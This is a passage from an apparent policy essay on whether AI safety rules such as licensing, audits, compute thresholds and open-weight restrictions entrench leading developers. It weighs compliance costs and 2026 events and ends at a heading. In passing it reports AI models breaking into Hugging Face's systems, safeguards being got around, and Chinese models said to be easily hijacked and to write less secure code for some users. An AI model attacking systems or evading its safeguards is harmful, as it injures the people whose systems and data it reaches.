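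The fall in new apps is better evidence, because Google's purge can't easily explain the similar fall in Apple's store. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers suggest the law had some effect, though a much smaller one than the headline figures imply. The study doesn't sort developers by size, so it can't show whether large developers gained from the missing apps.

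### Who pays most under American rules

Workplace safety and pollution rules are closer to AI safety rules than privacy law is, because they aim to prevent physical harm. In *Predation through Regulation*, Bartel and Thomas (1987) studied how two American agencies, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency, affected wages and profits. They separated the direct cost of complying from the indirect advantage a firm gains when regulation raises its rivals' costs, and found evidence of that advantage in American manufacturing. But industry-wide figures can't show how much each firm paid, and an industry's profits may change for many reasons besides regulation.

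Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) used much more detailed data in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* and found a different pattern. Their data came from a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014, which records how many people each workplace employs in each occupation and what it pays them. They rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then used the ratings to work out the share of wages each firm spends on compliance. The average was between 1.3% and 3.3%, depending on how broadly they defined compliance.

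The share was highest at firms with about 500 employees, where it was 47% greater than at the smallest firms and 18% greater than at the largest. Trebbi and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared firms within an industry or a state. They also found it in 14 million job advertisements, where mid-sized firms asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms did for the same occupation.

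This seems to contradict the Sarbanes-Oxley studies, but exemptions can explain it. Suppose each rule costs any firm it covers $30,000 a year, regardless of size, and the average employee earns $60,000. Small firms are exempt from most rules, mid-sized firms from a few and large firms from none.

| Employees | Rules that apply | Compliance as a share of wages | Share if all 20 rules applied |
|---|---|---|---|
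| 50 | 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 500 | 15 | 1.5% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In this example, the mid-sized firm pays the largest share, but without the exemptions the smallest firm's share would be by far the largest. Real differences are much smaller, partly because many compliance costs grow with the firm. But Trebbi and colleagues found support for both parts of the explanation. Exemptions matched the rise up to 500 employees, and large firms saved money by giving the work to specialists. The researchers found no evidence that uneven enforcement by agencies mattered.

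So the result shows only that American law shields small firms from much regulation, not that regulation is inherently easier on them. It may also understate small firms' compliance costs, since it leaves out work sent to outside lawyers and accountants, and a firm of ten people is unlikely to have its own compliance officer. The main weakness for judging the effect on competition is that the data cover only existing firms. Someone who reads the rules and decides not to start a firm never appears in the survey, and the estimates also exclude the one-off costs of learning the rules and setting up systems.

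### When a loss of competition is worth it

Even a clear fall in the number of firms leaves open whether the public is worse off. Let p₀ be the yearly chance of an accident without a rule, p₁ the chance with it, and D the damage the accident would do. Let C be what all firms together spend on compliance, and K what customers lose because there is less competition. The rule is worth having if

(p₀ − p₁) × D > C + K

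Suppose complying with a safety rule costs the industry $200 million a year, and weaker competition costs customers another $100 million. To justify those costs, the rule has to cut the yearly chance of an accident by at least three percentage points if the accident would do $10 billion of damage, or by at least 0.3 points if it would do $100 billion.

None of these studies measures every term in the inequality. Trebbi and colleagues measure costs and deliberately leave out benefits. Janßen and colleagues do roughly the same, describing their estimate as a cost for policymakers to weigh against the law's other aims. They report that the share of new apps asking for at least one kind of sensitive data fell from about 50% to 44%, but it was already falling, and they don't put a value on the drop. Iliev's result comes closest to a net figure, since share prices reflect both what investors pay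 for audits and what they gain from better accounts, but it covers only investors in the companies concerned.

For AI, K also depends on what the lost competitors would have done. Customers lose when safety rules drive out a start-up that would have offered a cheaper chatbot, but the public gains when they drive out one that would have released a dangerous model without testing it. Both start-ups count equally as lost competitors.

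### What AI rules might cost

In 2021 Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated for the European Commission what the EU's AI Act would cost suppliers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A supplier would need a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing and checking its product. Setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost about €71,000 a year. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft law, concluded that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. Renda's group objected that many businesses already had such a system and would not need to buy a new one.

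Frontier developers have different duties, so these figures don't apply to them directly. For a rough estimate, suppose a developer employs 20 people to write its safety framework, test its models and report to the state, and pays each $400,000 a year, about what Dave Karpf saw Anthropic offering for some entry-level jobs. Their pay totals $8 million a year. The table compares this with the cost of renting chips for one training run, again assuming that a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and costs $3 an hour.

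| Training computation | Where the figure comes from | Cost of the chips | $8 million team as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | Threshold in the bill Sacks criticised | $8 million | 96% |
| 10^26 operations | SB 53's threshold | $83 million | 10% |
| 10^27 operations | Roughly what leading models take | $833 million | 1% |

These shares are probably too high, because they leave out the cost of researchers and failed experiments. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that staff made up roughly 30% to 50% of the cost of developing several leading models. An $8 million safety team is therefore unlikely to drive out a developer that can afford to compete at the frontier, where chips cost far more. At 10^25 operations, the same team would nearly double the cost of the run, so Sacks's objection to the lower threshold is much stronger than his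 objection to regulating frontier developers at all.

Security may cost far more than paperwork and testing. OpenAI said that protecting its models during training and evaluation took "substantial engineering work" and that the safeguards "require meaningful compute", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the same article, doubted that competitors could absorb such costs as easily as OpenAI can. He is probably right about small developers, since a thief needs to steal the weights only once and a small company needs nearly the same defences as a large one. But SB 53 doesn't require most small companies to have those defences.

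### What carries over to AI

The companies that suffered most from Sarbanes-Oxley had floats of around $75 million. SB 53's revenue threshold would normally exempt an AI developer of that size from the law's most expensive duties. The Sarbanes-Oxley results are a better guide to the effects of a federal law with no size exemption or a very low threshold.

Developers would probably also try to stay below a threshold, as listed companies did. A company can control its training computation far more easily than its share price. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could cut it by a tenth and avoid California's definition of a frontier developer, unless later fine-tuning pushed the total over the threshold. The model would perform only slightly worse, but the company would no longer have to send the state incident reports.

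Safety rules may still hurt the developers they exempt, as rising audit fees hurt exempt companies. Few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. If a law makes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hire them all, a start-up that wants a voluntary test to reassure its customers will have to pay more or wait, and it may lose customers while it waits. A hospital unsure about its own legal position could also choose a large developer, for the same reasons that websites kept Google.

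Trebbi and colleagues' averages apply least to AI, because they cover the whole American economy and a few AI developers would barely affect them. AI developers have unusually few employees for their revenue, so a headcount exemption that works tolerably for factories could excuse a company with 200 employees and one of the world's most capable models.

The cost of complying with a new AI law may well fall over time, as it did under Sarbanes-Oxley once auditors and regulators gained experience. But a small developer has to survive the expensive early years first. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, small public companies waited eight years for Congress to make their exemption permanent.

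## Which AI rules would favour the leaders

A rule's effect on competition depends on which developers can comply at all, as well as on what compliance costs. A small developer that can't afford a safety test may find an investor who will pay for it. But once other people have downloaded a model, its developer can't comply with a law that requires it to be able to withdraw the model, however much it spends.

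### The 2023 debate over licensing

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, Sam Altman asked a Senate committee for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could also take a licence away, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer*. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he also wanted companies to test their models before release, let outsiders test them and publish the results. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar request.

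Altman preferred to license models based on what they could do, not how much computing power went into them. But he was reluctant to say which abilities concerned him when Senator Jon Ossoff asked, according to The Washington Times (2023). A vague threshold would be harder on a small developer, which would have to pay lawyers to find out whether it needed a licence, than on OpenAI, which would certainly need one. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was telling Congress he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

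Two months after the 2023 hearing, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made a more careful case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They pointed out that a model can gain dangerous abilities that its developer doesn't expect and may not notice before release. A check after release may come too late, because developers struggle to prevent misuse and other people soon copy, steal or republish the technology. Anderljung and his colleagues proposed safety standards, registration of frontier developers and a regulator with enforcement powers, possibly including licensing. They also warned that licensing could slow innovation and invite regulatory capture.

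In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that criminals would train models without a licence, so the government would have to monitor every large data centre, and progressively smaller ones as training got cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier of a given quality fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a training run that costs $83 million today would cost less than $2 million in seven years. They concluded that licensing would delay criminals by a few years at most.

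They also thought licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. If thousands of apps used the same model, one security flaw would affect them all. If every employer used the same hiring tool, a rejected applicant would be rejected everywhere.

These two objections partly conflict, because a licence that nobody can enforce can't keep competitors out. Both could still be right if start-ups obeyed the law while criminals and foreign laboratories ignored it. Licensing would then do a lot of harm to competition and little for safety. But enforcement is easier at the frontier, because a training run that keeps 10,000 chips busy for months is hard to hide. Someone who shares Amodei's view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk would be glad to gain a few years.

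### How a licence treats newcomers

A leading developer waiting for a licence can keep selling its existing models. A start-up with $60 million that spends $5 million a month has a year to bring in revenue or find new investors, and a four-month wait before its first release uses up a third of that time.

A company that already holds a licence may also have stronger legal rights than one that has only applied. American courts usually require a hearing before the government takes a licence away, but they give applicants less protection. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that free-speech law would not rule out regulating models, but that the government would have to define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in a model. If developers gained that interest only on approval, the law would protect those with approved models better than those still seeking approval.

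Licensing suits products that stay the same. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examined whether the American system for approving medicines would work for frontier models, and found that simply copying it would be a poor fit, partly because it is hard to say what the product is. A pill's ingredients don't change after approval, but Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that developers adjust their models almost weekly. If each change needed approval, a company with its own licensing department would manage much better than one without.

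The Food and Drug Administration charges several million dollars to review a new medicine but can waive the fee for a small company's first application, and an AI regulator should be able to do the same. A time limit on decisions would also help newcomers. But if a missed deadline counted as approval, an overworked agency would let some dangerous models through, so the agency would need enough staff to decide on time.

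### Licensing in 2026

No US law requires a licence to release an AI model, but the government began to act as if one did. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up voluntary reviews of frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. But in the same month the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, because researchers had found ways around their safeguards.

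According to *Model Panic* (2026), by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, the Commerce Department's action shut down access to the two models worldwide on 12 June. The next day the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face later used to analyse the July attack. GLM-5.2 scored within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. A licence requirement that covers only closed models can therefore hurt a market leader badly, because customers can switch to an open one.

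In July the White House began deciding which companies could use the newest American models, a choice OpenAI and Anthropic had previously made themselves, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). An official denied that the White House approves releases. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration finished its review framework on 1 August but showed it only to selected companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

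Secrecy favours the leaders however strict the review is, because a company that has read the criteria can prepare for them. It is also the easiest of these problems to fix. The government could publish the procedure and pass marks, and withhold only test questions that would help someone build a weapon.

Congress has several proposals of its own. In September three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would apply only to the most advanced models. By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models:

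- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a full licensing law, under which a developer of an advanced model would need approval before release.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and set safety standards that models must meet. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.
- The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and others support, goes further. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, and its secretary would decide what counts as advanced, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. When one official can change what counts as advanced, companies that can get a meeting with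 that official have an advantage, so a narrower definition in the statute would be fairer to newcomers. Even so, the law may well slow the leaders more than anyone else.

### Testing and audits

Tests look for dangerous abilities in a model, while audits check whether a company does what it promised. An audit of a company costs roughly the same however many models the company makes, but tests usually have to cover each model. If a developer pays F for its audit and f to test each of its n models, and its revenue is R, the share of revenue it spends is

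(F + n × f) ÷ R

A $2 million test costs 0.04% of a year's revenue for a model that earns $5 billion a year, but all of it for a specialised model that earns $2 million. Such tests therefore do the most harm to firms that sell many models, each to a small group of customers, such as hospitals or banks.

Updates make this worse if each one counts as a new model. A developer that updated its model weekly and paid $200,000 for each retest would spend about $10 million a year on a single product. A sensible law would require a new test only after a significant change, and would let one test of an original model cover most customised versions. Aviation regulators similarly certify an aircraft's design and then review only the modifications.

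The July version of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) had three levels of duty. The table also draws on *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute commentary.

| Developer | Who belongs | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | A transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
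| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | A published safety framework, registration and a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

About five companies would count as very large developers under the bill, so the most expensive duties would fall on the leaders. That would be surprising if the bill were designed to protect them. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that an earlier draft, from June, would have required audits twice a year. Supporters quoted by Representative Obernolte's office argue that the spending test leaves smaller innovators free to build products.

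The bill would still not require an audit of a developer that has billions of dollars from investors but no sales, because a developer counts as large only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. Dropping the revenue test would fix this and hardly affect start-ups, because few of them can spend $1 billion.

The bill would affect small developers mainly by requiring transparency reports. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, which could ruin a small company within weeks. Much depends on what counts as a substantial modification, which the bill would leave to a regulation due within 180 days. After 2008, large banks had the most success influencing technical rules of this kind.

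Some developers might be unable to get a test at any price. Under the July bill, a verification organisation could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a remedy. This gives evaluators a good reason to be careful, but it may also make them reluctant to test an unfamiliar design from an unknown company. The problem would not arise while only the five largest companies needed a licensed evaluator. If Congress extended the requirement to smaller firms, a public laboratory could test the models that private evaluators turned down. Competition for auditors is already likely to grow because a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside ones.

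The July bill's safety standard could also favour large developers if Congress applied it more widely. Evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If two models each had a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage in a year, each would have an expected damage of $500 million. At $20 of benefit per user, a model with 500 million users would pass with $10 billion of benefits, while a newcomer's model with five million users would fail with $100 million. A fixed limit on risk would treat both models the same way.

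Ball's 2025 proposal would make oversight voluntary. Private bodies, supervised by the government, would certify developers that met a high standard of care, and certified developers could not be sued for harm caused by customers who misused their models. Several bodies would compete on cost and method, which might keep prices down for small firms. But a start-up that couldn't afford certification could still be sued, while its largest competitors were protected. Customers and investors might therefore insist on certification anyway.

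### Open weights

A law can restrict open-weight models without mentioning them, by requiring something that a developer can't do once other people have copies of the model.

| Duty | Developer of a closed model | Developer of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release and publish the results | Can comply | Can comply |
| Watch for dangerous uses | Can comply | Only for customers of its own service |
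| Refuse dangerous requests | Can comply, though imperfectly | Users can remove the safeguards |
| Correct a flaw | Can update every user at once | Can publish a new version but can't make anyone switch |
| Withdraw the model | Can comply | Impossible |

Ball acknowledges the limits on monitoring and safeguards in a footnote. A law that required monitoring or withdrawal of every powerful model would therefore formally treat all developers alike but in practice ban the release of weights. Open-weight developers could not solve this by spending more on compliance, and a size exemption would help small ones but not a large one such as Meta.

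Liability can have the same effect. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The developer of a closed model can see what its model is doing and stop it, but the developer of an open model might be liable for copies that strangers had retrained, a risk insurers would struggle to price. Congress could limit the developer's liability to harm that the original model would also have caused, and hold whoever retrained the model responsible for the rest.

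The July version of the FRONTIER Act is less restrictive. It lists the release of weights as an example of a change that may require a new risk assessment, which a developer can carry out. It also lets the Commerce Department suspend a model in an emergency. A developer could comply by taking down its own copy, but this would do little good if thousands of other copies existed.

One sound reason to treat open release more strictly is that nobody can reverse it. Suppose testers miss a dangerous ability in one model out of 50, and criminals who exploit it do $1 billion of damage a month. If the model is closed and its developer notices the problem and withdraws the model after a month, the expected damage is 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million. If the model is open and the damage continues for two years until defences catch up, the expected damage is $480 million. Open release is then worthwhile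 only if it benefits the public by at least $460 million more than closed release.

The benefits of open models might well be that large, because they let many companies avoid paying for closed ones. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of frontier open models probably outweighed the added risk, but thought this could change with the next generation. R Street Institute asks whether restricting one source of an ability controls the ability. Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April 2026 because the model was skilled at hacking, but similar abilities appeared elsewhere within weeks. If criminals can already get an equally capable model, publishing another one adds little danger, but this argument can't justify the first open release of a model with a new ability.

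Rules that apply before release would harm competition least. Evaluators could test a model with its safeguards removed, since users can remove them too. A developer could also offer a powerful model as a closed service for six months, then publish the weights if nothing went wrong. After release, the law could require whoever runs the model for customers, such as a cloud company, to monitor for misuse. This would reduce misuse but not prevent it, because the requirement would not cover people who run the model on their own machines.

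### Compute thresholds

A threshold of 10^26 operations exempts small developers because, on the earlier estimate, the chips for a run of that size cost about $83 million. A 2025 federal bill on testing used the same threshold to cover frontier models but not ordinary commercial AI, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

As computation gets cheaper and training methods improve, a fixed threshold would come to cover small firms with harmless models and miss dangerous models trained with fewer operations. Ball warned that it would reach smaller firms. If the price of computation fell by 30% a year, a training run at the threshold would cost about $14 million after five years. Ball also estimates that better methods improve training efficiency by around 400% a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today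 could be matched in two years with about 4 × 10^24, far below the threshold.

Distillation creates another gap, because it can give a small model some of a much larger one's abilities with a fraction of the computation. The small model will be exempt unless the law also counts the larger model's training. Ball adds that many thresholds failed to cover the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run.

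The July FRONTIER Act would let regulators raise its computation threshold but not lower it. This protects small developers as chips get cheaper, but it does nothing about dangerous models that need less computation. In its commentary, the Canary Institute proposes letting regulators only lower the threshold. A better rule would let them move it in either direction after a public review, with enough notice for developers to plan. The law should also count only the computation a developer carries out itself, so that a start-up doesn't become a frontier developer just by customising someone else's large model.

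A well-funded open-weight developer that crosses the threshold is in an awkward position, but if the law mainly requires disclosure, as California's SB 53 does, it can publish its safety framework and reports and then release the weights. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, calls mandatory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

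But if the law requires control after release, the developer must either keep its best models closed or train them with less computation. Open models would remain legal but would always be weaker than the leaders' closed ones, so the leaders could charge more to customers who need the best model available. A threshold that exempts every start-up can therefore still protect the leaders, because their most threatening competitor may be another large company that gives its models away.

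### Measures against Chinese open models

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on the day Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and American officials were soon considering several ways to keep Chinese open models out of the country. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that on 21 July Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". Bessent said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones.

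Under a ban, Moonshot would lose some customers and American start-ups would lose a free model to build on. Official warnings might have much the same effect without a law. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), a long article in China's state-run Global Times, describes a campaign to make companies afraid to use Chinese models. It quotes Ball's July post, "you just need to direct every agency to issue soft law that creates FUD", meaning fear, uncertainty and doubt. Ball later described the post as a prediction, but the quoted sentence reads more like advice, although a Chinese state newspaper had a strong motive to choose the most damaging sentence.

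The article also criticises a milder proposal by Tal Feldman, who once built AI models for the American government. Feldman wanted a label of origin on any product that uses a Chinese model. A label costs little and leaves the choice to the customer, but it might drive away cautious buyers, such as banks, even when the model is safe.

Banning distillation would be the worst of these options for competition. Fedasiuk says that every AI laboratory uses the technique, including on its own models, and that a ban would be unenforceable because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He argues that if developers could prevent distillation, this would protect two or three leading laboratories at the expense of everyone else. He would instead punish Chinese laboratories that commit fraud on an industrial scale to get models' answers. He expects this to slow Chinese progress but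 not stop it, because the laboratories do serious research of their own.

These proposals had little to do with the July break-in. R Street Institute was already arguing against limits on open models on 7 July, before the break-in became public. The models that broke into Hugging Face were American and closed, and Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to investigate. Bessent made his threat on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, but gave theft as the reason. Western governments mostly justify restrictions on grounds of privacy, cybersecurity, censorship and dependence on China, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

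Each of those reasons supports something narrower than a ban. The privacy argument applies to Chinese apps that send data to China, but a company can run downloaded weights on its own servers without sending data anywhere. The security argument is stronger. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests which found that Chinese models are far easier to hijack than American ones, and that their safeguards are far easier to bypass. It adds that several write less secure code for some users than for others. A security test for models from any country would catch these faults. Dependence on China is a better reason to support American open models than to leave start-ups without any. A ban on all Chinese models, safe or not, is easier to justify as trade policy than on any of these grounds.

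The break-in does give governments a reason to test the best open models before release, if those models will soon match the hacking ability of the ones OpenAI was testing in July. That reason applies equally to American open models, which is why Amodei, who opposed a ban, wanted the same tests for all.

The leaders might gain less from a ban than their critics assume. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* finds that Kimi K3 offered no clear saving over competing models after accounting for its speed and the length of its answers. Many customers also pay several times the price of an open model to stay with a closed one. A ban would bring the leaders no extra revenue from customers who would have stayed anyway. But some American companies have moved work to Chinese models to save money, and a later release might be both better and cheaper.

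### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

Leading developers want permission to cooperate against distillation and other security threats without breaking antitrust law. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, introduced on 23 July, would allow this. Companies could share information about AI security risks and agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models if they gave written notice first, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. Google endorsed the bill.

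This would solve the antitrust problem that makes a voluntary slowdown risky. But the leaders could also use the same meetings to agree to refuse service to a start-up that was becoming a competitor. The bill covers only cooperation whose exclusive purpose is security, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop abuses. Officials might still find it hard to tell a security decision from a commercial one.

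Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute proposed in October that laboratories claiming the protection should have to release capable open-weight versions of their models in return. The releases would follow a predictable schedule, and each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. American companies release open models irregularly, so start-ups can't plan around them and often choose Chinese ones. With regular releases, many hosting companies could offer the same American model, and competition would push its price towards the cost of the computing power.

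This has advantages over a ban. It would reduce dependence on Chinese models by giving start-ups an alternative, and it would make the leaders strengthen their competitors in exchange for a legal privilege. The evaluation would address at least some of the danger of releasing a model irreversibly. The evaluators would have to be independent of the laboratories, though, because a laboratory that didn't want to publish a model could exaggerate its risks.

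Forced openness can also raise prices. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a leading developer, a business customer that adapts its model, and a new competitor that arrives later. When the leader discloses more, the customer can adapt the model more easily, but can also switch to the newcomer more easily. A leader that hopes to keep the customer charges a low fee at first. If the law requires full openness, the leader may give up on keeping the customer and charge more before the newcomer arrives. The customer then puts less effort into adapting the model. The public loses overall only if this early harm outweighs the later benefit of easier switching.

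The Manhattan Institute's plan is milder than full openness, since a laboratory could decline the deal or publish a weaker version of its best model. Small companies that develop open models might still suffer, because they would have to compete with free models from OpenAI and Google. If Congress passes the July bill as it stands, the laboratories will get much of the protection without the deal and will have little reason to accept it.

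### Burdens and remedies

The remedies in this table would reduce the harm to competition. Some, such as a time limit on licensing decisions, would also make AI slightly less safe.

| Rule | Safety purpose | Who bears the heaviest burden | Who could not comply at any price | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Stop a dangerous model before release | Start-ups waiting to sell their first model | Open-weight developers, if the licence requires control after release | Published criteria, time limits and a fee waiver for first applications |
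| Tests and audits | Find dangerous abilities and check companies' promises | Firms with many models and little revenue from each | Developers that no qualified evaluator will accept | One test for a family of models, and a public laboratory as a last resort |
| Duties to monitor users or withdraw a model | Limit harm that tests failed to predict | Open-weight developers | Open-weight developers of any size | Tests without safeguards before release, and monitoring by whoever runs the model |
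| Compute threshold | Confine duties to the models most likely to be dangerous | Developers just above the line | Large open-weight developers, if the duties continue after release | Regular review in both directions, counting only a developer's own computation |
| Ban on Chinese open models | Keep insecure models out and reduce dependence on China | American start-ups that build on them | Chinese developers, however safe their models | The same security tests for every model, and sanctions only for fraud |
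| Antitrust protection for leading developers | Let them share warnings and delay risky models together | Competitors outside the group | Nobody, since cooperation is voluntary | Scheduled open-weight releases in return |

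## How rivals and open-source advocates resist, and when they succeed

Small developers and the volunteers who build on open models rarely have lobbyists in Washington. In July 2026, some of the largest companies in the world helped them by campaigning publicly against restrictions on open weights. Opponents of a rule can also go to court, ask for an exemption, or persuade a governor or president to veto it.

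### The letter of 24 July

On 19 July David Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The next day Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on the top Chinese models. Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter on 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and two non-profits, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views.

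The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without training a model themselves or paying frontier prices for every task. They said customers could also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. On safety, they pointed out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also thought people attacked with advanced AI would need comparable models to defend themselves.

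The letter acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model after release and modified versions are hard to trace. Conceding this, its opponents' main point, makes the letter more credible. But it said little about what to do if a released model turns out to be dangerous. It called for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which would mean waiting for harm to occur. Regulators can reasonably wait when a maker can recall its product, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

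OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the original list of signatories. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) pointed out that these three had the most to gain from a crackdown. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories on the first day, including OpenAI, while Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google both joined over the weekend. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) put the total at more than 270 by 3 August. Signing required almost nothing of the signatories, so the total mostly measures how well the organisers knew the industry.

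OpenAI's signature is surprising because Axios had reported two days before the letter that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But OpenAI could sign without giving up much. The letter did not mention China or Moonshot (Shepard, 2026) and opposed only "premature" restrictions, so a company could agree with all of it and still support a ban on Kimi K3. The signatories also defended distillation as a normal technique, which surprised the programmer Simon Willison, but they acknowledged legitimate concern about unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. OpenAI and Google could therefore maintain their complaints about Chinese laboratories.

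Anthropic never signed, and Amodei replied on 27 July, opposing a ban but asking for government tests. He wrote that whether open models are riskier "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", as Perrigo reports. The signatories also wanted rigorous evaluation, so the two sides were closer than they appeared in the publicity. They differed mainly over whether a government should do the testing before release.

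### Hugging Face's Chinese model

On the same day as Amodei's reply, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open cybersecurity tools. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than 120 partners, including Microsoft, Amazon, Hugging Face and SpaceXAI, but not OpenAI or Google. Some of the tools are useful whatever one thinks of open weights, such as the file format Hugging Face contributed, which stores a model's weights without letting anyone hide executable code among them. The alliance also asked policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

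Its main evidence was Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. The company used the Chinese model to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. It had first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. According to Fortune (2026), the company later identified those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

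The story suited the campaign well, especially since the attackers were also closed American models. But a developer could also avoid refusing defenders by vetting them and relaxing its safeguards for those it approves. The table compares a victim's options.

| Choice | Can the victim use it at once? | Who sees the attack data? | Can attackers use the same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model with ordinary safeguards | Yes, but it may refuse | The developer | Yes, if they get around the safeguards |
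| Closed model for vetted defenders | Only with approval in advance | The developer | Only if they deceive the developer or steal an account |
| Open model on the victim's own machines | Only if it has enough chips and has prepared | Nobody outside | Yes |
| Open model on rented machines | Usually | Possibly the hosting company | Yes |

Vetted access would have solved Hugging Face's main problem if the company had applied before the attack, and it probably would have qualified because it is well known. A regional hospital or a small software company might not think of applying until it was under attack. Approval might then come too late, since the July attackers spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Developers could reduce this problem by approving emergency requests at any hour, although a hacker could pretend to be a victim.

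But vetting does not keep the data private. Hugging Face valued keeping the attacker data, and the credentials mentioned in it, on its own systems. It didn't yet know whose models had attacked it. If it had used an OpenAI model for the analysis, it would have sent a record of its compromised credentials to the company whose models had taken them. A closed developer could offer to run its model inside a customer's systems, but few small customers could arrange this in the middle of an attack.

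Running a large open model also takes expensive chips, which Hugging Face had but many victims would not. Those victims would have to rent machines and trust the hosting company with at least some of their data, so mostly larger organisations would benefit from the privacy advantage.

Hugging Face's experience is a good argument against banning Chinese open models, since a ban might have denied the company its best tool. It is a much weaker argument against testing them, because GLM-5.2 might have passed the tests. One successful defence also can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers. That would require knowing how many attackers use them, which attackers don't report. Hugging Face drew a more careful conclusion than its supporters, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines.

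### What the signatories stood to gain

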